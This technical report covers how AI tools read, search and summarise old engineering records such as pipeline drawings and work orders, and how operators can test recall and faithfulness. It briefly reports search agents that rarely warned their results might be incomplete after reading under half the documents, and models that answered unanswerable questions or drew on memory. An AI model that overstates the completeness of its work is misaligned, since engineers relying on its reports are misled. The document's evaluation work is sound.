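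A plant diagram also shows which valve connects to which pipe. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models read such connections in 1,200 computer-generated diagrams, including circuits and networks. It used the F1 score, which falls when a model misses items or invents them. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% for labelled items and 81.1% for the connections between them. On a set of real-world network diagrams, it scored 68.7% for connections. A small model that the researchers trained for the task scored 91.6% for connections on the generated diagrams but only 53.2% on the real ones, so an operator should not rely on a vendor's score if the test drawings were unlike the operator's own.

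These results support using AI to index the text on old drawings, but not to decide which valves isolate a pump, unless an engineer traces the lines on the drawing.

### Handwriting, crossed-out text and RAG answers

OCR systems vary widely in how accurately they read handwriting. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 570 difficult documents from industry. On the handwritten ones, GPT-4o scored 57.3 out of 100 and Hunyuan-OCR scored 98.4. Even the high score doesn't measure how often a system detects one small correction on a printed page. When a model can't read the writing, it may output made-up text. *CHURRO* (2025) describes an 18th-century Dutch letter that a model transcribed as "This is a letter", in Dutch.

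Sun and colleagues then fed the OCR text into a RAG system and scored its answers. With perfect text, the system answered every question correctly. OCR errors lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of error. On pages with watermarks, the language model could often work around damaged words, and answer accuracy was about 90%. On documents where color, underlining or crossing out carried meaning, OCR accuracy averaged 83% but answer accuracy only 53%.

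In the paper's example, someone had crossed out "ninety (90)" days in a contract and written "sixty (60)". The OCR kept both numbers but dropped the strikethrough, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the language model attributed the conflicting numbers to a drafting error. OCR could make the same mistake with PG&E's pressure log for Line 132, where 390 was crossed out and 400 psi written in. With one of the OCR systems, answer accuracy on such documents fell by 41 points, while the share of the needed evidence that the search returned fell by only 11 points. Better search would therefore not have fixed most of these answers.

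When scanning software misses a handwritten correction, the text it produces shows the old printed value with no sign of the change. Operators should have software flag any page with handwriting or crossed-out text, and have a person read the flagged pages that contain critical values.

### Dates and revision numbers

Most drawings have a title block, a panel with the drawing's number, title and dates. *Title block detection and information extraction for enhanced building drawings search* (2025) points out that the same information can appear under different labels, such as "Drawing description" and "dwg desc". Dates are harder, because one drawing can have separate dates for drafting, checking, issue and revision, and scanning adds another. If software took the scan date as the document's date, segment 114's drawing from 1956 would look newer than the 1988 work order that corrected it.

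Some drawings have no revision information to extract. Seefried and colleagues labelled the main panels on 749 drawings and found no revision block on 55 of them. Their search system breaks ties in favor of the newer document, which is a sensible default, but the newest drawing may show a proposal that nobody built, while an older one shows the installed equipment. Their test also merged successive revisions of a drawing before scoring, so a good score doesn't show that the system returned the current revision.

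At intake, the operator should record the drawing number, revision, issue date and status, such as "as-built", "proposed" or "superseded". The operator should enter "unknown" for any of these that the page doesn't give. Warning signs include two drawings with the same number but different revisions, both marked current, and a series that jumps from revision B to revision D.

### Linking each page to its asset

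Often only the first page of a work order has the job number. If someone removes the staple and the pages go through the scanner out of order, page 2 may be linked to no asset or to the wrong one. Pages with no asset are easy to find with a database query, but someone has to read a page to notice that it is linked to the wrong asset.

The operator can reduce this risk by recording the box, folder and page position of every scan and by comparing the number of images with the page count in the inventory. Even with searchable text, which PG&E's scanned job files lacked, a tool without folder information may find "0.250 inch" but be unable to show which pipe it describes.

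Misreading 114 as 141 may produce the number of another real segment, so software should check that the asset number exists and also compare the diameter, location and installation year on the page with those of the asset. It should record whether it linked the page to the asset using a number printed on the page or using the folder, because the folder would link a misfiled page to the wrong asset. Later edits to these links need separate controls.

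### Checking the results

Reading each critical value with two different systems catches many errors. If each system independently misreads 10% of values, both will be wrong about 1% of the time, and even then their readings will often differ. A person has to settle disagreements on about 18% of the values. *OCR-EDR* (2026) used a similar method, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately comparing the same OCR results with the page images.

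Gardella and colleagues saw hints that traditional OCR and vision-language models fail in different places, but they say this needs more testing. They also found that different models invented different words for the same unreadable patch, so comparing the models' outputs can expose invented text. Two systems can still make the same mistake if, for example, a stain covers a decimal point.

Range and unit rules catch some of those shared errors. A wall thickness of 375 inches is impossible, and 3.75 inches is very unlikely on a gas main. A pressure with no unit also needs checking, because a test recorded as "400" may have been in kilopascals, and 400 kilopascals is only 58 psi. The rules should flag a value but leave it unchanged, because software that replaces an unusual thickness with the usual one adds another assumed value to the records.

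An error can also produce a believable number. A 0.875-inch wall is thick for 24-inch pipe but possible, so the operator has to check it against other information. If the mill certificate gives the pipe's weight as about 95 pounds per foot, the wall is 0.375 inch, because pipe with a 0.875-inch wall would weigh about 216. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, one model changed a total from $426,370 to $420,370 but copied the amount in words correctly, so comparing the two would have caught the error. When two documents disagree, the scan may be wrong or the original records may conflict, so someone has to look at both pages. Agreement means less if one document was copied from the other, as with the maps at Gretley.

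Finally, a person should compare a random sample of values with the page images. A simple random sample can miss the most important fields. Suppose an archive has 100,000 extracted values, of which 2,000 are wall thicknesses, and that software got 10% of the thicknesses wrong but only 0.1% of everything else. Overall accuracy would be 99.7%. A random sample of 300 values would include about six thicknesses, and the chance that all six were correct is:

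0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

More than half the time, the sample would contain no wall-thickness errors. If the operator instead checked 300 thicknesses, it would expect to find about 30 errors. If it found none, it could be about 95% confident that the error rate in that field was below 1%.

The sample should also include extra pages with dense or complicated layouts, because *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that such layouts sharply increased errors for several models. Checkers should write down what they see on the page before looking at the database, because starting from the database would miss any value the software skipped. They should also compare a few boxes of paper with the scans, page by page, to find pages that were never scanned. If a critical field fails, the operator should have the whole field read again, and until then the AI tool should show engineers the page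 image instead of the extracted value.

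## Testing whether the search finds every relevant record

A page the search missed is harder to notice than a misquoted one, because the reader has nothing to open and compare with the answer. The answer about segment 114, for example, looked complete without the 1988 work order.

To find out how many relevant records a search missed, someone has to look at records it didn't return. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, London School of Economics, 2026) proves that checking only the returned records can't put an upper limit on how many it missed. Reviewers who read every returned record would see the same thing whether the rest of the archive held no relevant records or nothing but relevant records.

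### Recall, precision and "no record found"

Two numbers describe how well a search worked:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the archive

precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents returned

Suppose an archive holds 14 documents about segment 114, and a search returns ten documents, of which seven are relevant. Its recall is 50% and its precision is 70%. A tool could reach 100% recall by returning the whole archive, so a recall figure is of little use without the number of results. A cut-off also limits recall. If the tool passes only ten documents to the language model, recall here can't exceed 71%, even with perfect ranking. An operator should ask the vendor where the cut-off is and whether users can see the results below it.

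A reviewer can easily measure precision by reading the search results, but recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many relevant documents the archive holds.

Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, described a search failure that led to a wrong answer. Working at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), they built a RAG system on 20 documents, totaling 6,662 pages, for the Farley nuclear plant. When they asked for the containment's design pressure, the search retrieved a generic document that gave "[55] psig", with brackets that probably marked a number for each plant to replace. The tool's answer was 55, but the plant's own safety analysis report gives 54.

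For another question, the search missed a page in that report with the answer, and the model answered from its training instead. When the researchers asked what MSLB stands for (main steam line break), the search fetched irrelevant text, and the model replied that it didn't know because the provided context had no information about the acronym. This was true of the passages the model had received, but an engineer could easily think it applied to all 20 documents.

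These are selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate. The model that wrote the answers, Phi-3-small, is also small and old. A newer model might have detected the brackets, but it still couldn't have cited a page the search didn't fetch.

As with the missing map at Quecreek, failing to find a record doesn't prove that none exists. A tool should therefore report "no record found in the collections searched", never "no record exists".

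### Keyword search, search by meaning and both together

Keyword search usually ranks passages with a formula called BM25, which scores a passage higher if it contains the words in the query, especially rare words, and adjusts for the passage's length. Search by meaning compares an embedding model's vectors of the query and each passage. Published results differ on which works better, largely because the tests use different questions and documents.

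In a test on engineering drawings, reported in *Index Light, Reason Deep* (Xu, 2026), keyword search found the right page much more often than two vector-based methods. Xu works for OpsMate AI, which sells this kind of system. The test used 1,323 questions about roughly 450 pages of bridge drawings, many of them nearly identical. Keyword search put the right page in the top three results for 68.0% of the questions, compared with 30.7% for an embedding model and 20.1% for ColPali, which creates vectors directly from page images. When the language model received the right page, it answered correctly about 93% of the time, so most of the wrong answers came from search failures.

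The comparison favored keyword search in two ways. First, 82.9% of the questions, which an AI model wrote, included a drawing number or similar locating information. Second, the keyword index contained drawing titles and text from the pages, while the embedding index contained AI-written descriptions. Keyword search using only the titles still reached 49.4%.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested search methods on questions that each need evidence from several documents. With the full question as the query, the keyword search method BM25 placed only 13.7% of the evidence documents in its top 1,000 results, compared with 76.7% for the best embedding model. In *SAGE* (2026), where documents were longer and the evidence more scattered, BM25 consistently beat embedding search. Results also depend on how the software splits the files. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), BM25 gave one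 AI agent its highest recall on short passages but was the worst method on whole documents. An operator therefore can't choose a method from these averages and has to test the options on its own files.

Many systems run both keyword and embedding searches and merge the rankings. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) explains that keywords suit fixed acronyms, while embeddings can match "charge-collection efficiency" to "collected-charge fraction". The gain depends on which search a system already uses. On English and Marathi government documents, *Hybrid Retrieval for Government Scheme Search in English and Marathi* (2026) found that adding embeddings to keyword search raised recall only from 0.946 to 0.950, but that the combination ranked results far better than embeddings alone. *PILLAR* (2026) cites a 2024 test by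 Anthropic in which adding keywords to embeddings cut search failures from 3.7% to 2.9%. It also notes that many simple RAG systems still use only embeddings, so a buyer should ask whether a tool searches by keyword too.

Merging can also push an exact match down the list. A common formula adds up a passage's positions in the two rankings:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + keyword rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + meaning rank)

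Suppose the 1988 work order for segment 114 ranks 1st by keyword but 60th by meaning, because it is a terse form. Its merged score is about 0.0247. A wordier page about segment 141 that ranks 15th in both lists scores about 0.0267, so it ranks higher. For asset numbers, it is safer to retrieve every exact match first and use the merged ranking for the rest.

The table applies this to four kinds of search term common in infrastructure records. Its entries are inferences from how the methods work.

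| Search term | Keyword search | Search by meaning | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset or part number, such as 114 | Finds exact matches, but misses a page if OCR misread the number | May rank 141 nearly as high | Exact matching that also tries common OCR errors |
| Mile post 40 | Misses a letter about "mile posts 35.84 to 46.59" | Unlikely to recognize that 40 is in the range | Storing the start and end of each range as numbers |
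| Old name, such as "static line" for a sensing line | Misses it without a list of synonyms | May find it if the model has learned the term | A list of former names, compiled with long-serving staff |
| Abbreviation, such as MSLB | Finds the abbreviation but misses the full phrase | May not know rare abbreviations | The site's own list of abbreviations |

Adding text from bad scans can make a keyword index worse. Xu also tested a scanned steel catalog whose rotated tables had produced garbled OCR text. An index built from the table of contents put the right page in the top three for 65.6% of questions. Adding the garbled text cut this to 24.7%. But in one section with clean OCR, adding the text raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 15 questions. Whether to index OCR text should therefore depend on the quality of each page.

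Revisions of the same document are hard to tell apart using embeddings because their text is almost the same. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked a standard RAG system about version 2.0 of a program, and it ranked the manual page for that version last of seven. They also tested amended British laws. Organizing the index by version raised answer accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points over ordinary search. A simple filter on recorded version numbers did nearly as well as their more complex system with its record of changes removed (85.5% against 86.1%), so an operator that recorded revision numbers at intake could get much of the benefit from a filter alone.

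An engineer investigating a pipe often needs every version of a record. A filter that kept only the newest revision could hide a conflict between versions that the engineer needs to see.

### Agents that search in several rounds

An AI agent can read its first results, change the query and search again, which helps with questions that no single query would answer. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) tested such an agent on *BrowseComp-Plus*, which has 830 questions and roughly 100,000 documents. The agent used only keyword search and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents.

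That figure is generous because each query could return up to 1,000 documents, and the agent initially received excerpts from only five. It received excerpts from 73.6% of the evidence documents and opened or cited only 58.9%. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these numbers as recall. The most useful one for an engineer is the share of relevant documents that the tool shows.

Finding enough evidence for an answer is also easier than finding every relevant document. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, University of Pennsylvania, November 2026) tested the harder task on ten collections in law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. About 5% of the documents in each collection were relevant. The two OpenAI agents, running GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, found 63% and 70% of the relevant documents on average. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82% but also returned many irrelevant documents, so its F1 score,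 though the highest of the three, was only 64.4%.

All three agents could recognize relevant documents, with F1 scores of about 93% or 94% on samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant. They struggled with larger collections. The OpenAI agents' recall averaged 80% and 84% when they searched a tenth of each collection, and fell to 48% and 53% as the collections grew. They relied on text patterns instead of reading every document, and rarely warned that their results might be incomplete, even after reviewing less than half of the documents.

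Zhang and colleagues also wrote a simple program that had a much weaker model, GPT-6-Luna, read every document. It found 80.8% of the relevant ones, almost as many as Opus 5.5, and processed less text. An operator could do the same with one pipeline's job files before an important decision, but reading all of Diablo Canyon's reported 2 billion pages for each question would be impractical. Operators would still need a recall test, because the program missed about a fifth of the relevant documents even though it read them all.

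### How Atomic Canyon trained and tested FERMI

FERMI, the search engine behind Neutron and NIVA, falls between keyword search and search by meaning. In most embedding models' vectors, no single number has an obvious meaning, but each non-zero number in a FERMI vector is the weight of one item in a nuclear vocabulary, according to Atomic Canyon's model description, *fermi-1024*. That vocabulary includes "NRC" as a single item, while a general model might split it into pieces.

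Atomic Canyon first built a base language model with this vocabulary, using documents from the NRC's public archive. It then taught the model to search using MS MARCO, a general collection of questions and passages, and had it imitate the scores of an existing search model. FERMI therefore learned what makes a good search result mostly from everyday questions.

There was no public nuclear benchmark, so the company wrote its own, FermiBench. It reports NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. FERMI scored 0.74 in the version for shorter passages and 0.72 in the version for longer ones, compared with 0.64 for a general model of the same type. On general benchmarks the models were about equal. This is reasonable evidence that the nuclear vocabulary helped. The published comparison doesn't include ordinary keyword search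 or a standard embedding model, the alternatives a plant would probably consider.

Atomic Canyon announced the better-known figure of 98% for the top ten results in 2024, based on real users' queries. The figure for the top five was about 93%. These are hit rates, which count a search as a success if at least one correct result appears. If a valve has ten relevant work orders and the tool finds one, the hit rate for that search is 100% and the recall is 10%. Neither the announcement nor the model's description gives a recall figure.

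The benchmark that Atomic Canyon and INL announced in September 2025 was meant to be a common test. Its tasks would include document retrieval, regulatory compliance checks and technical questions, according to Nuclear Engineering International. INL would contribute nuclear expertise and public data, and Atomic Canyon would write the evaluation software. The partners promised to release everything under open licences. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said in Latitude Media's *Atomic Canyon, Idaho National Labs to set AI standards for nuclear* that the company wanted "a neutral third party" involved. Involving one is sensible, but Atomic Canyon would still be helping to write a test for the kind of search tools it sells.

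The six-month schedule ended in March 2026. The project does not appear to have published the benchmark or any results as of early December. The Mapes et al. paper also came from INL, but it predates the partnership and is not part of the benchmark.

### Sampling the documents that the search left out

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over the relevant documents from a collection of thousands or millions. One of their checks is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents the search left out and count the relevant ones.

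Suppose an operator searches its archive for pressure test records and the search leaves out 2.2 million pages. The operator writes down what counts as relevant, fixes the search settings, and has software choose 3,000 of the excluded pages at random. Engineers read them and find nothing relevant.

If a share p of the leftover pages were relevant, the chance of drawing 3,000 pages and finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

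p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size. Since 0.1% of 2.2 million is 2,200, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about 2,200 relevant pages remain. There may be none, but the test can't show that.

When relevant pages are rare, a search can miss most of them and still get a low elusion result, such as 0.1%. If the search found 500 relevant pages and missed 2,200, its recall was 500 ÷ 2,700, or about 19%. The test result is consistent with any recall from 19% to 100%. Operators should therefore ask vendors how many relevant pages the search could have missed, as well as the percentage.

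Larger samples lower the bound, but the reading time rises quickly. The table assumes that each sample contains no relevant pages and that a person reads one page per minute.

| Leftover pages sampled | Relevant pages that could remain (95% bound) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 2,200 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | about 220 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | about 20 | 5,000 hours |
| about 2.1 million | 0 | about 35,000 hours |

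Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no other method of choosing pages can do much better than this when an operator wants a guarantee that holds for any possible archive. To rule out a single missed page with 95% confidence, someone would have to read about 95% of the leftover pages. An elusion test is therefore practical for ruling out thousands of missed records but not for ruling out a single one, and a single missing map led to the flood at Quecreek.

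An operator can get more from the same effort by sampling where a missed record would matter most. For example, 20,000 of the leftover pages might come from the job files for one old line in a populated area. If engineers read 3,000 of those at random and find nothing relevant, the 20,000 probably contain no more than about 20 relevant pages. Reading all 20,000 would take about 333 hours, and the only remaining errors would be the reviewers' own. Neither result applies to the other 2.18 million pages, so the operator still needs a general sample. Pages with handwriting or poor OCR are also worth sampling separately, since the search is most likely to miss those.

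A second search by a different method can point to records the first may have missed. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four ways of screening a set of research papers all rejected the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, and two turned out to deserve a full reading. This is an easy way to find some missed records, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how many there are, because the second method can miss relevant records too.

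If one of the 3,000 sampled pages is relevant, the bound rises to about 3,500 pages. Engineers should find out why the search missed that page, fix the problem, and then test the search on a new random sample. Reusing the old sample would make the search look better than it is, because they adjusted it to catch the relevant pages they saw there.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every relevant page, but they can miss many. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed a test that the law firm Redgrave ran on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant. If engineers overlooked relevant pages at that rate, the bound of 2,200 would become about 3,300. Engineers may miss fewer, because many pages name the pipe they describe.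 The operator can check by mixing pages already known to be relevant into the sample and counting how many the reviewers recognize.

The Redgrave test measured recall directly, using a different kind of sample. The expert read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection and found 73 relevant ones. A generative AI tool had selected 64 of them, for a recall of 88%, and an older machine-learning process had selected 47, or 64%. With only 73 relevant documents, the 95% interval for the AI tool ran from 78% to 94%. This method works when relevant documents are common. If only one document in 10,000 were relevant, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

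The two recall figures also weren't comparable. The older process counted a document only if the junior lawyers had approved it too, while the AI tool had no such filter. Without the filter, the older process found 97% of the relevant documents, but it selected about three-quarters of the collection to do so. Cormack and Grossman have a stake in the outcome because they recommend their own rival method in the same paper, but this objection holds regardless. An operator comparing two search tools should check that both figures cover the same steps and a similar number of results.

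### Seeded tests with known documents

An elusion test covers one search, but engineers may ask a tool thousands of different questions. For everyday use, an operator can run a seeded test, in which it chooses documents it knows are relevant, writes questions that should find them, and counts how many the tool returns.

The seeds should include the records the search is most likely to miss, such as a faint microfiche page, a work order that uses a line's former name, a letter that covers a range of mile posts, and a drawing whose number OCR misread. If the operator has to create documents for the test, it should put them in a separate copy of the index, because someone could later mistake a made-up pressure chart in the real archive for evidence.

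Some test questions should have several relevant documents that conflict, and the tool should pass only if it returns all of them. For segment 114, that means both the 1956 drawing and the 1988 work order. A test set modelled on PG&E's records could include both versions of the pressure log for Line 132. Requiring every document is much stricter than measuring a hit rate. If a tool finds each document 95% of the time, and the misses are independent, it will return both documents in a pair about 90% of the time and all four revisions of a drawing only about 81% of the time. A separate test should check whether the answer mentions the conflict.

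The operator should also ask about records that it knows are not in the index. A good tool will report that it found nothing in the collections it searched, instead of offering the closest match, such as a test chart for segment 141.

If a tool finds every one of 300 seed documents, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar documents. This may not hold for documents that are harder to find, because people tend to choose seeds they remember, and those are often the easiest. The operator should withhold the test questions from the vendor and replace any that the vendor has used to improve the tool.

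Past investigations are a good source of seeds. If Diablo Canyon's staff kept a list of the documents they found during their long valve investigation, the plant could search for the same valve with Neutron and count how many of those documents it returns. The list would leave out anything the staff missed, so engineers should read the tool's extra results before counting them as errors.

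## Testing whether answers and summaries follow the records

Even when a search finds every relevant record, the language model may misstate the records or omit parts of them. Suppose this time the search finds both documents about segment 114, the 1956 drawing and the 1988 work order. To test the tool's answer, someone has to compare each statement in it with the two documents and then look for omissions.

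### Checking one answer claim by claim

The checker first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. "It dates from 1956 and has a 0.375-inch wall" contains two claims, and in both "it" should become "segment 114". Each claim should keep qualifiers such as "not", "about", "may" and "until 1988", because dropping one can change the meaning. Ideally, the checker should do this before opening the documents, because someone who has just read the drawing can easily rewrite a vague claim to match it.

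The checker then opens the passage cited for each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or absent. Absent means the passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim. If the passage doesn't support the claim, the checker searches the other documents the model received. If one of them does support it, the claim is faithful but the citation is wrong. The checker should record this error separately, because an engineer who follows the citation won't find support for the claim.

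Suppose the tool answers: "Segment 114 is 24-inch pipe from 1956 with a 0.375-inch wall throughout, and it passed a pressure test."

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Segment 114 is 24-inch pipe | Supported | The drawing gives this diameter |
| Segment 114 dates from 1956 | Supported, with an exception | The drawing gives this date, but a crew replaced 40 feet in 1988 |
| The wall is 0.375 inch throughout | Contradicted | The work order records a 0.250-inch wall on the replaced section |
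| Segment 114 passed a pressure test | Absent | Neither document mentions a test |

The operator should report both the share of claims that fail and the share of answers with at least one failed claim. In 100 answers of ten claims each, 20 failed claims are 2% of the total, but they could affect 20 of the answers.

This procedure can't detect omissions. If the tool had answered only "Segment 114 is 24-inch pipe", it would have passed. To test for omissions, someone who hasn't seen the answer reads the source documents and lists the facts an engineer asking that question would need, including exceptions, later changes, failed tests and disagreements between documents. For segment 114, the list might be the diameter, the original wall thickness, the 1988 replacement, and the replacement's length and wall thickness. The tool's actual answer above includes two of these five facts.

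Some omissions matter more than others. If the tool leaves out the thinner wall, an engineer could calculate a design pressure of 656 psi for pipe whose correct design pressure is 438 psi. Leaving out the length of the replaced section is less serious, because an engineer who knows about the replacement can look up where it starts and ends.

The list can also be incomplete because the documents themselves are incomplete. The Merrimack Valley work package, for example, left out the sensing lines. An experienced engineer should therefore add to the list anything a document of that type ought to contain, so that the test also checks whether the tool reports that it is missing.

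### What the published benchmarks measure

In 2024, researchers at Stanford University tested AI tools for legal research, some of which vendors had advertised as avoiding hallucinations. The tools answered from retrieved documents but still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that giving a model documents does not eliminate unfaithful answers. The products have changed, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Much of the later work tests language models on a shared set of documents instead of testing finished products.

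Google DeepMind (2024) introduced one such test, FACTS Grounding, in which a model has to answer a request using an attached document. The original version had 1,719 examples. Three AI models judged each answer, first on whether it addressed the request and then on whether the document supported it. An answer had to pass both checks, so a model couldn't score well by giving short, safe replies that ignored the question.

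*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports results from December 2025 for this test and for a separate one in which models answer factual questions from memory. The table gives the scores of six models.

| Model | Answers from a supplied document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
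| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher, but the comparison between columns is still useful. Gemini 3 Pro answered from memory much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored about 5 points lower with a supplied document, a gap larger than the margins of error. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that a newer model will follow their records more closely, and they should repeat their own tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

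Some answers may have failed because they didn't address the request, so a score of 70% also doesn't mean that 30% of the answers contained unsupported statements.

Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how faithfully they summarize articles. It keeps its test articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them. The error rate excludes articles that a model declined to summarize, so a model that refuses the hardest ones can look more faithful than it is. A buyer should also ask for the refusal rate.

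The result also depends on the software used to detect errors. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's original leaderboard has used the company's own detection model, HHEM, since 2023. Vectara developed FaithJudge because existing detectors had limitations. FaithJudge gives an AI judge examples of errors that people have already marked.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that the detector HHEM caught only 26.9% of the unfaithful answers in a set of 408 answers, with no false alarms. If it performed the same elsewhere, a reported error rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 19%.

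Human annotators miss errors too. The 408 answers come from RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark, and its original annotators marked 86 unfaithful passages in them. When other annotators reviewed the same answers, with two people working independently on each, they marked 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled RAGTruth's full evaluation set of 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many unfaithful answers as the original labels showed.

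Of the 3,540 newly marked passages, about 39% were generalizations that went further than the source, 25% were errors of number or logic, and 18% presented an inference as a fact. In another 8%, the model replaced what the source said with something it had learned in training. For example, one article named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", and the model wrote "John Doe". Another said that 100 people were ill, 95 of them passengers and 5 of them crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Errors like these are easy to miss because the wording looks familiar from the source. An operator building its own test should have two people check each answer separately and compare their marks.

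### Making the model quote its source

Stopping the model from changing the words it quotes can reduce such errors. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Constrained Hybrid Decoding for work such as aircraft maintenance, where technicians have to follow approved manuals exactly.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score and picks one, usually with a high score. Under Constrained Hybrid Decoding, the model writes normally until it produces an opening square bracket, which starts a quotation. From then on, the software changes the scores:

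new score = old score, if the token continues an exact run of text from a retrieved passage or closes the quotation

new score = −∞, for every other token

The model can't choose a token whose score is −∞. The software finds the permitted tokens by looking up the quotation so far in an index of the retrieved passages. If no token can follow, for example because the passage has ended, the software closes the quotation and the model writes normally again.

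Suppose the passages about segment 114 contain "0.375 inch" and "0.250 inch". Once the model has quoted "0.", it can continue with 375 or 250 but not with 500. The constraint does not affect how it chooses between the two. The method therefore prevents the model from inventing a thickness, but the model can still quote the wrong one.

Signé and colleagues tested three small open models on four sets of questions. Two sets were medical, one was general, and one had 1,420 questions about aviation and space. That last set comes from SQuAD 2.0, a general collection of questions about short texts. It contains no maintenance manuals, so the test doesn't show how the method handles tables, revisions or part numbers.

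With the constraint, between 98.1% and 100% of quotations matched the source exactly, depending on the model and the questions. When the researchers only told the same models to put quotations in brackets, each model averaged between 64% and 87%. The lowest single result was 37.1% for one model on one of the medical sets. The few failures with the constraint seem to have happened when a model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which the software didn't recognize as the start of a quotation.

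The models did less well at choosing what to quote. On the aerospace questions, the quoted text included a correct answer in 80% to 89% of cases when the model received only the right passage. With four irrelevant passages added, the range fell to 75% to 87%.

They also had trouble recognizing when there was nothing to quote. About a quarter of the aerospace questions had no answer in the passage, and the models were instructed to reply "No answer" to those. The F1 scores of 0.88 or higher, which the paper describes as strong, measure how well the models identified the answerable questions, and a model that answered everything would have got 0.86. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that, with the constraint on, the models answered between about 43% and 79% of the unanswerable questions. The results were similar without the constraint, so it didn't cause this. But if the record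 for segment 114 is missing, a tool with this constraint could quote segment 141's record word for word, and the exact quotation might make the wrong answer more convincing.

Training can also affect what a model does when the search fails. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer that they don't know only when the answer is in neither the retrieved text nor the model's own memory. If the search fails but the answer is in the model's memory, the training rewards the model for giving it. This makes sense for general knowledge but is the wrong rule for a records tool. A model is unlikely to have learned the wall thickness of segment 114 in training, so it might give an assumed value, such as the usual thickness for that kind of pipe.

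An operator can test whether a tool's answers follow the records by using altered copies of its documents, kept apart from the real archive. In one copy of a drawing, it changes a thickness of 0.375 inch to an unusual value such as 0.391 and checks that the tool's answer changes too. In another, it deletes the thickness and checks that the tool reports finding none.

Constrained Hybrid Decoding takes 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer on the longer medical documents, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds for ordinary generation. An engineer would hardly notice the difference. A bigger obstacle is that the software has to change the model's token scores, so the operator must either run the model itself or use a vendor that builds the method in.

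A simpler check works with any model. After the model writes its answer, software searches the source text for each quotation and rejects the answer if one doesn't match exactly. Neither approach detects scanning errors. If OCR misread 0.375 as 0.875, "0.875" is an exact quotation of the text the model received. The tool should therefore show the page image beside each quotation.

The words around a quotation are also unchecked. In "Segment 114 has a wall of '0.250 inch'", the quotation may be exact, but the model could have taken it from a passage about another pipe. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the quoted text, and that the model still decides which text to quote.

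### Checking the claims afterwards

Yu and colleagues' RT4CHART system automates the claim-by-claim check, including for sentences outside quotations. A language model splits the text into claims and judges them in four steps.

1. It splits each sentence of the answer into claims, without seeing the source documents.
2. It compares each claim with one part of the documents at a time, in windows of 25 sentences that overlap by 10. If any window contradicts the claim, the provisional mark is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting window is enough for "supported". If no window does either, the mark is "absent".
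3. It checks each claim again, this time against all the documents together. This can change the mark, for example when the segment number is in one window and the wall thickness is in another.
4. It flags the whole answer if any claim is contradicted or absent, and shows the sentence concerned with any evidence for or against it.

The researchers tested the system on the 408 answers that other annotators had relabelled and on the full set they had relabelled themselves. They first used GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, and then GLM-4.7, a stronger model.

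| Test set | Model used for checking | Unfaithful answers caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 answers | GPT-4o mini | 71.8% | 84.5% |
| 408 answers | GLM-4.7 | 98.3% | 80.8% |
| 2,675 answers | GPT-4o mini | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| 2,675 answers | GLM-4.7 | 99.2% | 66.3% |

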